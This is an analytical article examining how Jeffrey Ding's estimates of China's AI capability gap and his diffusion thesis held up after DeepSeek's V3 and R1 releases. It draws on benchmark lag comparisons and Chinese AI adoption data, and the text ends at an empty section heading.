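# How Jeffrey Ding's assessments of China's AI standing fared after DeepSeek

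## What Ding had claimed before DeepSeek

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, particularly the contest over artificial intelligence between the United States and China. His newsletter, ChinAI, has published weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI since 2018, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Ding reports more than 17,000 subscribers on his website's *Public Engagement* page.

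In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. Both were open-weight models, meaning that anyone could download their trained parameters and run them. The releases seemed to refute Ding, who had argued for almost seven years that outsiders overrated China's AI. Whether they did depends on what he had written and when. Some of his claims were about frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, and the capability gap, which is how far China's best models trail America's, usually measured in months. Others were about how widely a country uses AI.

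### The 2018 index

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017. Eight months later, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to correct four "myths" about China's approach, including that China was winning an AI arms race. To counter this myth, Ding built an AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. The index gives equal weight to four components, which Ding called drivers, and scores each by averaging one or more proxy measures.

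| Driver | Proxy measures (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015; funding for makers of FPGAs, a reprogrammable type of chip, 2017 | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at the AAAI conference, a leading AI meeting, 2015 | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017; investment in them, 2012–2016; equity funding for AI startups, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
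| AI Potential Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China's capabilities were about half of America's by this measure. Ding also tested the best counterargument, that data would matter more than everything else, which he attributed to Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ding calculated that data would have to count for over four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to be equal. (The figures in his table put the break-even weight at about 5.2.) The data component was also the least reliable, because Ding had no figure for the American share of the world's data and used phone users as a stand-in.

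All of this described the years from 2012 to 2017. Ding called the index a first-cut estimate and said the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the exact numbers. None of the eight proxies measures what an AI system could do, so a strong Chinese model released seven years later does not contradict the scores. Showing that the scores were wrong would take better data on 2017 or a good argument for different weights.

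The report came closer to a forecast on chips. Ding wrote that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". Chinese factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand for integrated circuits. Four of the top ten American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, the graphics processors best suited to training AI, but none of the top ten Chinese ones did. He also gave evidence pointing the other way. Between 2014 and June 2017, the number of Chinese machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers rose from 76 to 159, while the American number fell from 232 to 168. Because Ding wrote "may", little short of China's chip industry matching America's within a few years would have proved him wrong.

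Ding was more generous about algorithms. He wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world but could not yet match the leading countries in the most innovative research. He returned to this distinction between inventing and following in his later work.

On June 7, 2019, Ding testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor relations with China, at a hearing titled "Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion" (USCC 2023). A month later, in the *Fortune* article *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) summarized Ding's view more bluntly, in Vanian's own words, as the claim that China's prowess in AI "is exaggerated", and contrasted it with the conventional wisdom that China was close to becoming the world leader. As a statement about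 2019, the claim would be wrong if China had been level with the United States that year, but it includes no date by which China would or would not catch up.

### Two joint papers in 2023

By 2023 the argument had moved to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ding co-wrote his two main assessments of these models, and the two assessments are not fully consistent.

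In April 2023, Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, which examined 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They judged the top Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones, based on size and test results. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training, and within about a year and a half Chinese developers had built models with 207 and 245 billion. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for example, set a new record on SuperGLUE, a standard test of language understanding.

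Ding and Xiao found more trouble in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. They measured it in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second sustained for a day. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3,650. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, used 4,095 to train its Yuan 1.0 model, so at least one Chinese developer had access to enough compute. But Huawei stopped training its PanGu-α model early, after 796, and Alibaba cut the training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. Only three of the 26 models were documented as trained without chips from the American company Nvidia.

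In the same study, Ding and Xiao wrote that WuDao 2.0, a 2021 release from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with a reported 1.75 trillion parameters, "was overhyped in a few ways", mainly because it was a series of separate models and not a single one. People later applied the word "overhyped" to Ding's whole position. It is a fair shorthand for his general message, but in this study he used it only for that one release.

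*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in *Foreign Affairs* two months later, was harsher in tone. It reported that Chinese researchers the three had spoken with put Chinese language models "at least two or three years" behind the American state of the art, and perhaps more. The essay itself said that China trailed by "years, not months". Helen Toner, the lead author, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose summary credits the argument to her alone. Ding put his name to the essay, but treating it as his personal verdict overstates his part in it.

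Timing may explain part of the gap between "not far behind" and "years." The April sample ended in 2022, whereas the June essay also covered Ernie Bot, Baidu's answer to ChatGPT. Baidu had launched it with only prerecorded examples, and it struggled with simple arithmetic. Ding and his coauthors also changed how they judged models. In April Ding and Xiao had accepted parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, but in June the three authors warned that more parameters do not by themselves make a better model. They did not name a benchmark they had used to measure the lag. Their figure of two or three years, the one people remember, rests on private conversations, which makes it weaker evidence than the 26-model study.

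Their reasons were more specific than the number:

- Chinese teams relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad. The authors compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and expected Chinese progress to slow if innovation slackened elsewhere.
- Chinese factories could only make chips several generations old. The authors found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and three on Chinese-made ones.
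- Censorship imposed a cost. Developers have only crude ways of controlling what a language model writes, so a company that fears the consequences of one forbidden answer has to block many harmless ones. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models could not even count to ten, since that would mean writing eight and nine, and 89 calls to mind the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Draft rules of April 2023 would also have made developers verify the truth of their training material.

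The essay mainly argued that fear of falling behind China should not stop Congress from regulating AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the Senate in May that regulation might slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" get ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that this fear was overblown. They recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

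The claimed lag described June 2023, and a Chinese model that matched the American leaders that summer would have refuted it. The forecast that China "does not appear poised to surge ahead" was looser, but the two claims together give a rough test. If the lag had stayed at two years, Chinese developers would have reached the American level of mid-2023 in mid-2025 at the earliest. Ding and his coauthors never said the lag would stay constant, but their policy advice made little sense unless the gap lasted for some time. A Chinese laboratory that reached the frontier with its own methods, on limited compute and under the same censorship, would count against all three of the reasons they gave.

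### The diffusion thesis

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and find uses across many industries. Most scholars of great powers had looked at who invents such technologies first and who dominates the new industries that grow out of them, an approach known as leading-sector theory. Ding's diffusion thesis holds instead that the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology into everyday use across firms, industries and regions gains the lead in productivity, regardless of who invented it. He argued that this spread depends on "skill infrastructure", the schools and training that produce a broad base of ordinary engineers able to apply the technology, rather than on a small group of star scientists.

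According to Princeton University Press, the book covers three industrial revolutions. The last, the computer revolution, shows its reasoning most clearly. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other fast-growing sectors. In the early 1990s Japan's output per head peaked at around 85 percent of America's, and its total output reached 71 percent. Leading-sector theory implied that Japan would become the leading economy, but it did not. Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, where universities had built up computer science degrees, while computerisation in Japan never went deep enough into services to raise productivity across the economy. The gains were slow to appear. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity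 boom came only in the 1990s.

David Kang, a reviewer in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), thought there were simpler explanations than slow computerisation for what held Japan back. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and its politicians put off economic reforms for decades. China has four times America's population, so in Kang's view it can match the American economy with a quarter of the output per head. Ding answered that he measures power by economic size and efficiency combined, and that on this measure Japan came closer than China has so far. His answer addresses population, but it does not show that slow computerisation, rather than the lack of reforms, held Japan back, and evidence from one country is not enough to settle the matter.

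Ding's thesis favoured the United States in AI. Drezner quotes Ding's judgement that "at present, the United States is better positioned" to develop the skills that AI requires. Ding had separately tried to measure China's diffusion deficit, its weakness at spreading technology compared with its strength at inventing it, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. His judgement about skills again describes the present but implies a forecast, because under his thesis an advantage in skills should later lead to an advantage in productivity.

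If Chinese firms adopted AI more widely and more productively than American ones, Ding would be wrong about the United States and China, but his theory would still hold and would then predict China's rise. If a country pulled ahead in productivity by keeping the best AI to a few firms, that would be evidence against the theory itself. A Chinese model as good as the American ones is not evidence of either outcome. Either could take a long time to appear, because Ding expects a "protracted gestation period" before a general-purpose technology raises productivity. Drezner objected that a theory with so long a delay is more useful for explaining the past than for guiding anyone in the present. Ding has also kept his claim narrow. In a 2025 interview with ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, he said that the book did not offer an overarching explanation of why Britain became a great power, only an account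 of how technology could have given it economic leadership, if technology was the driving force.

### Whether Ding ruled out catching up

When Ding assesses China's standing in these works, he never says that China could not catch up. In 2018 he thought it "too early for firm conclusions" about the long run. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, the most dismissive of the works, allows that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". Victor Seow, another of the roundtable's reviewers, read the 2024 book as leaving open whether China's spending on education and infrastructure would overcome the barriers to diffusion. The remark about hardware, with its "if it happens at all", is the bleakest, but it concerns only chips.

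Still, a reader of the 2023 essay would not have expected Chinese models to nearly match American ones soon. Ding and his co-authors told Americans not to fear an "imminent" Chinese surge in language models, and DeepSeek released V3 eighteen months later. It is fair to judge them on that expectation, but they did not predict that China would always lag.

DeepSeek's releases bear most directly on model quality: how large the capability gap was in 2023, how fast it closed, and whether imitation, scarce compute and censorship held Chinese developers back as much as the three authors thought. Judging how far AI has spread through the Chinese economy requires evidence from firms and workers rather than benchmarks. Chip policy is a separate question. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Ding had described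 China's dependence on foreign chips in both 2018 and 2023, but that dependence does not prove that cutting off supply is wise or effective, which he addressed separately in his 2024 writing on the chip war. A country needs chips both to train models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer its users, so a shortage that failed to stop one good model could still limit how many people get to use it.

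## DeepSeek and the gap between the best American and Chinese models

A week before DeepSeek released V3, Ding was still defending the 2023 essay. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast of 19 December, he said the "illusion" in the essay's title was the belief that China was poised to overtake the United States, and he called China "very much a fast follower". He recalled that the 26 Chinese models he had examined were "still pretty far behind the US", a harsher verdict than the "not far behind" he and Xiao gave in April 2023. He did revise one point, saying that the shortage of good Chinese-language data had "faded a little bit" because Chinese laboratories now trained on English text as well.

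### V3 and its price

V3 came out on 26 December 2024. An ordinary language model uses all of its parameters to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits much of the network into many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token only to the experts that score highest for it, plus some shared experts that process every token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or about 5.5 percent, are active for any one token. V3 therefore has the capacity of a very large model but needs far less computing per token.

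In such designs, the router may keep choosing the same few experts, leaving the rest idle and the chips doing less useful work. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable number to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert had too many tokens and raising it when it had too few. This number affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their output gets. V3 refined the version of the expert design that DeepSeek had already used in its previous model, V2.

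V3's training cost drew more attention than its design. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. This main stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 and the final stage of training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million.

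This figure covers one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and depends on the assumed GPU rental price. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost about $8.4 million. In the final stage, DeepSeek also used a reasoning model from its R1 series to improve V3, but the cost table does not list the cost of building that model. The figure is good evidence that the run was efficient, but it can't be compared with a company's total spending. Lim (2025) made such a comparison in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*, writing that DeepSeek competed "at a fraction of OpenAI’s budget".

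DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable in quality to two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 was stronger in mathematics and weaker on factual questions in English. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reached a similar result. It averages four benchmarks after setting the best score on each to 100, and GPT-4o scored 95.5 and V3 94.1. DeepSeek had matched GPT-4o about seven months after OpenAI released it in May 2024.

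### R1 and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, four months earlier, but had not published its training method. DeepSeek published R1's training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek began with the base version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. A mathematics problem has a definite final answer, and test cases show whether a program works. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and simple rules rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping to the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward with the rest of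 its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, leaving aside the reward for format. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and limits how far the model can change in a single update. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

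DeepSeek first ran this procedure without showing the model any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Combining its answers from several attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. Its answers also grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand example conversations, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 sample answers, a quarter of them from areas such as writing and translation.

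In DeepSeek's launch results, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on two mathematics tests, by 79.8 percent to 79.2 on the AIME and 97.3 to 96.4 on MATH-500. It trailed o1 by 71.5 to 75.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *On DeepSeek’s r1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged R1 "still a notch below o1" in output quality and further behind the models OpenAI was about to release, but thought its price was unbeatable. His impression is compatible with the test scores, since R1's training concentrated on the kind of problem these tests contain.

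### The market's reaction and Ding's

DeepSeek surprised people partly because so few had heard of it. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek* that even China's AI community rarely discussed the company before December 2024. On New Year's Day, the Nvidia scientist Jim Fan called it the year's "biggest dark horse" among open models, Jiang and Perez (2025) reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

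Investors took longer to react. On Monday 27 January the technology-heavy Nasdaq, an American stock index, fell 3 percent. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, or about 17 percent, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. By then the $5.576 million figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so the fall is better evidence of how suddenly people noticed DeepSeek than of how good its models were. Weijin (2026) noted in *DeepSeek-V4* that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Nvidia's shares rose more than 4 percent and the company was worth over $5 trillion.

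Ding was following DeepSeek before the crash. On the day R1 came out, he published issue #296 of ChinAI, "DeepSeek goes left, ModelBest goes right", which centred on a translated Chinese article about DeepSeek and ModelBest, another Chinese AI company. *The New York Times* quoted him that week on how Chinese start-ups were building more efficient models. On the evening of 27 January, he discussed DeepSeek on Wolf Blitzer's CNN programme.

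Ding gave a fuller answer in March 2025, when he restated his diffusion thesis to the podcast host Kaiser Kuo and stressed that the most advanced economies had always competed for the lead in basic breakthroughs (Kuo 2025, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*). On this view, a strong Chinese model is no great surprise and not much of a threat. Ding held the thesis before DeepSeek's releases, so he did not invent it to escape embarrassment. But he defended it without either withdrawing or upholding his 2023 estimate.

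In April 2026 Ding gave DeepSeek a more flattering title, calling issue #356, on the V4 release, "DeepSeek as Road Builder". The issue featured two translated articles, "DeepSeek Overly Understated" and "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek", and a table of the techniques that various companies had developed to save computing power and memory on long texts. He was still deflating hype, though, and two weeks earlier had put "overhyped embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots, in the title of issue #354. He revised one of his reasons before DeepSeek's releases, and afterwards he moved the argument to diffusion without openly conceding the point about models.

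### How far behind Chinese models have been since

In 2023 Ding and his coauthors relied on what researchers told them, but analysts now usually calculate the lag from test scores. Dborin explains the method in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Analysts take the best open-weight model's score on an index and find when the best closed model, which can't be downloaded, reached the same score. If an open model reaches in December a score that a closed one reached in September, the lag is three months.

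This comparison of open and closed models works as a rough substitute for comparing China with America, because China has produced most of the best open-weight models since DeepSeek. However, it leaves out closed Chinese models.

The gap was smallest around the release of R1, according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. The investor Tunguz describes a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers: open and closed models were level for nearly a year after R1, and then new American models pulled ahead in 2026.

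DeepSeek's next major model, V4, did not change that. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). Its own researchers placed V4 "3 to 6 months behind" the best models, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* added that it felt further behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, estimated the gap at about eight months, but the programmer Simon Willison called V4 "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

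Other Chinese companies then overtook DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model in the world on 3 December, when the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka published *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index, and in October it published a separate estimate for cybersecurity.

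| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the best models, April 2026 | 3–6 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | V4 and the best American models | about 8 |
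| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, 3 December 2026 | about 3 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and the questions can end up in its training data. Neither is easy with a private benchmark, where the measured lag is roughly twice as long. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, finds open-model laboratories very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but he considers closed models "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. If he is right, public scores understate the lag.

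The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows while American companies release new models and drops on the day a better open model appears. Raschka measured it on a single date, whereas Epoch AI averaged over months, so the difference between three months and four does not show that China is catching up. Measuring the lag in months can also obscure how large the difference in ability is. Another Epoch average, of three months, corresponds to about 7 points on its index. Its four-month average for 2026 corresponds to 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Three months is probably at the favorable end of the range for China, and eight to ten months at the unfavorable end.

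### Whether the 2023 estimate aged badly

The essay's lag of "at least two or three years" can mean two things, and the record treats them differently.

One reading, which looks back as Dborin's method does, is that the best Chinese models of June 2023 were as capable as American models had been in 2020 or 2021. This is plausible, since GPT-3, the yardstick for Ding and Xiao's Chinese sample, dates from June 2020. But nobody can confirm the number without a named benchmark.

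The other reading is a forecast that China would need at least two years to reach the American level of mid-2023. That forecast was wrong. The best American model at the time was GPT-4, released in March 2023. In December 2024, V3 matched GPT-4o, a later and stronger model. That was 21 months after GPT-4 and 18 months after the essay, and another Chinese model may have passed GPT-4 earlier. The error is small if the forecast is taken as two years but large if it is taken as three. Every estimate in the table is under a year, so "years, not months" has been out of date since DeepSeek's releases at the latest.

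Some of the essay's reasons held up better than others. The authors had expected Chinese laboratories to depend on foreign research. DeepSeek did follow OpenAI into reasoning models, but it had to work out its own training method, which it then published. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) attributes the strength of recent Chinese models to clever engineering and innovative use of mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning. Censorship did not prevent DeepSeek from building a strong model. It may have mattered less than the authors expected because R1's gains came from mathematics and programming, where few answers are politically sensitive.

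Most of the criticism targets a general attitude rather than Ding. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes R1 as the model that "blew away all those preconceptions", but the forecaster it names is Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford who had predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching the level of ChatGPT. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The President's Inbox Recap*, Adam Segal, a technology specialist at the Council, also spoke in general terms about how DeepSeek had upended assumptions about the rivalry. The criticism most damaging to the essay comes from *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, which says China had been catching up "in plain sight". If so, the mistake was missing a trend, which can't be excused as bad luck with one unusual company. Critics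 who do name Ding, such as Drezner and Kang in the roundtable on his book, dispute his theory of diffusion rather than his estimate of the lag.

Defenders of the sceptical view have replied that people overreacted to DeepSeek. Four days after the market fell, the University of Sydney's *Why DeepSeek's AI leap only puts China in front for now* (2025) rejected the "knee-jerk" assumption that China now had an enduring lead, and events have supported that. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that V4 was "not competitive with frontier U.S. models" and gave no sign of a shrinking gap. Zhang Chi, who worked in the AI laboratory of the Chinese company ByteDance until 2026, said in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that he thinks the gap is widening. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*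 (2026), Lambert dismisses the idea that China will "assuredly" catch up as too simple, although he was surprised that American companies, with far more computing power, had not pulled further ahead.

These replies support only part of the essay. They support what Ding told The New Bazaar, that China was not about to overtake the United States, and the best models were still American in December 2026. But they don't support the claim that China was years behind. China was still behind by three to ten months, but the essay's advice to Congress was based on a much larger gap.

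## Whether China spreads AI through its economy, and what open-weight adoption shows

In Ding's theory, a lag of a few months in model quality matters less than whether Chinese firms use AI. He had argued since 2023 that China was weak at using new technology, and he had figures to support this.

### How Ding measured the deficit

Ding (2024) argued in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that scholars judge a country's technological strength too much by what it invents. He had already given his main figures to Congress's US-China commission in February 2023, in his testimony *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*.

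Ding started from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted these indicators into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. The first included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The second included the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower average is better.

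| Country | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranked almost level with the United States at inventing technology but about 20 places lower at spreading it. The United States also ranked worse on diffusion than on innovation, so some drop is normal, but China's drop was more than twice as large.

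The result depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. For example, close links between businesses and universities help a technology spread, but they also help firms invent things. Most importantly, the index covers technology in general and predates ChatGPT, so it can show only that China had been slow to spread earlier technologies.

Ding's evidence on actual adoption is more direct but even older. China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States, in a 2017 index of access to and use of information technology. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding considered this gap important because he expected businesses to get much of their AI through the cloud. He acknowledged that China had spread mobile payments and high-speed rail quickly but saw them as exceptions.

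Ding still cited the 2017 ranking in September 2024, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*. There he compared China with the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its output on research than the United States did. One international comparison of nine areas of technology ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

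For AI itself, Ding counted the universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, which he defined as those employing at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones qualified. Ding wanted a test of quality because China's large number of computer science graduates can make its workforce look stronger than it is. But conference papers measure research, not ordinary engineering skill. The test excludes a college with excellent practical courses but no such papers, and it treats a university with one published researcher the same as one with a hundred. His later evidence about people is more relevant. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its labour ministry reported a shortage of 5 million.

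In his 2023 testimony, Ding advised the commission to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's S&T capabilities", a warning about science and technology generally, not only AI. He forecast that the American lead "should endure". He limited the argument to long-run economic growth and said it had less bearing on prestige, supply chains and military power. He also thought it was too early to judge China's new AI degrees, which the education ministry had approved in 2018.

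### What Ding said after DeepSeek

Ding's newsletter turned to the use of DeepSeek's models within weeks of the market crash. The podcast directory PodM8 lists an issue from February 2025 on tests of 18 outside companies that offered DeepSeek's models and one from March on China's AI talent. That month he summed up his thesis for Kuo as a question of which country has the best channels between its "Silicon Valleys" and its "Iowa Cities". (Ding grew up in Iowa City.)

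By then DeepSeek appeared to be spreading through China very fast. A Chinese think tank reported that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" it by early March, and the *Financial Times* described a national push to install it everywhere from hospitals to local government offices. Ding responded in July with ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, which drew on an article by Erica Zhao in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone.

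Zhao had looked at how these organisations installed DeepSeek. Many bought an "all-in-one machine", a server that arrives with the model already loaded. Sales staff told her that they received hundreds of enquiries a day in early March, but only a little more than ten a day from April. Of the vendors she asked, only one had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. Hospitals were hard to sell to because the machines might not serve enough people at once in a large hospital, and small hospitals often had outdated computer systems. Some vendors had also announced that their products worked with DeepSeek before adapting them.

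Ding concluded that state-owned companies and local governments had bought the machines largely so that they could say they had adopted DeepSeek. This is good evidence against taking the count of 72 governments at face value, but weaker evidence about the whole economy, because it comes from people selling one kind of product, and their sales don't include firms that use DeepSeek through an app or an online service. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, which draws on conversations with AI founders and people at cloud companies, found that Chinese firms' distrust of data security slows their use of both cloud services and AI.

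Ding has not changed his view of the deficit. In May 2026, he wrote in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that his earlier research "thoroughly debunks" the idea that China would win at adoption if its models were nearly as good as America's. His evidence was that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He gave no year for that figure, which is close to the ratio for 2018.

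### How much China uses AI

Ding criticised the Chinese government's 2017 plan for concentrating on invention. The government has since adopted a goal much like the one he recommends. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to build AI into every sector, which the government first outlined in 2024. Recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan made the initiative official policy and called AI a general-purpose technology.

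In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI Plus that, according to Meta-Guide, call for adoption of "smart terminals" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Because the targets include smart devices, sales of new phones could help meet them without making any firm more productive.

Estimates of how many people in China use AI vary widely. China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, and compares this with a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Wire China (2026) cites a much lower estimate from Microsoft, while S&P Global (2026) got a much higher one from a survey of adult internet users.

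For data on businesses, China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over* cites figures that China's planning agency took from the research firm IDC, and *AI juggernaut* cites surveys by the consultancy Gartner.

| Reported by | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Innovation Watch | Everyone in China, December 2025 | Any generative AI product in the past six months | 42.8% |
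| China Innovation Watch, from the St. Louis Fed | Working-age Americans, November 2025 | Adoption of generative AI | 54.6% |
| The Wire China, from Microsoft | People in China, 2025 | Any generative AI product during the year | 16.3% |
| S&P Global | Online adults in China, 2026 | Generative AI | 89% |
| China AI Dispatch, from IDC | Chinese industrial firms, 2025 | AI "penetration" | 47.5% |
| *AI juggernaut*, from Gartner | Firms in Greater China | Generative AI | 43% |

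In the first two rows, China is about 12 points behind the United States. But the Chinese share includes children and the very old, and the American one does not, so the real gap is probably smaller and may not exist. China's share also rose faster, by 25 points in a year compared with about 10 for the United States.

Microsoft's 16.3 percent is hard to reconcile with 42.8 percent. It may be partly out of date, since it is close to the Chinese figure of 17.6 percent for December 2024. According to The Wire China, any such count is difficult because people who use adapted copies of open models are hard to find, and apps with built-in AI can add users who did not seek it out.

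The business figures rose even more steeply. IDC's share for industrial firms grew almost fivefold in a year, from 9.6 percent in 2024. Gartner's rose from about 8 percent to 43 percent in less than a year. If these numbers are even roughly right, the figures from 2017 and 2018 no longer describe Chinese business. But "penetration" might mean a production line that depends on AI or one office with a chatbot, and Ding's argument depends on that difference.

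The evidence on depth of use favours Ding. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) found chatbot use in China "broad but remains shallow", although it said heavy users might signal faster and deeper adoption. American use may be shallow too. Ding cited a 2024 survey in which only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT daily, and wrote that the gap between having AI and using it was not unique to China.

Ding's final test is productivity. He cited estimates that growth in China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell from 2.8 percent in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after. A lasting recovery in that growth, led by AI, would be the clearest evidence against him. But he expects a long delay before AI raises productivity, so the lack of a recovery less than two years after R1 is only weak evidence that he is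 right.

### Chinese models abroad

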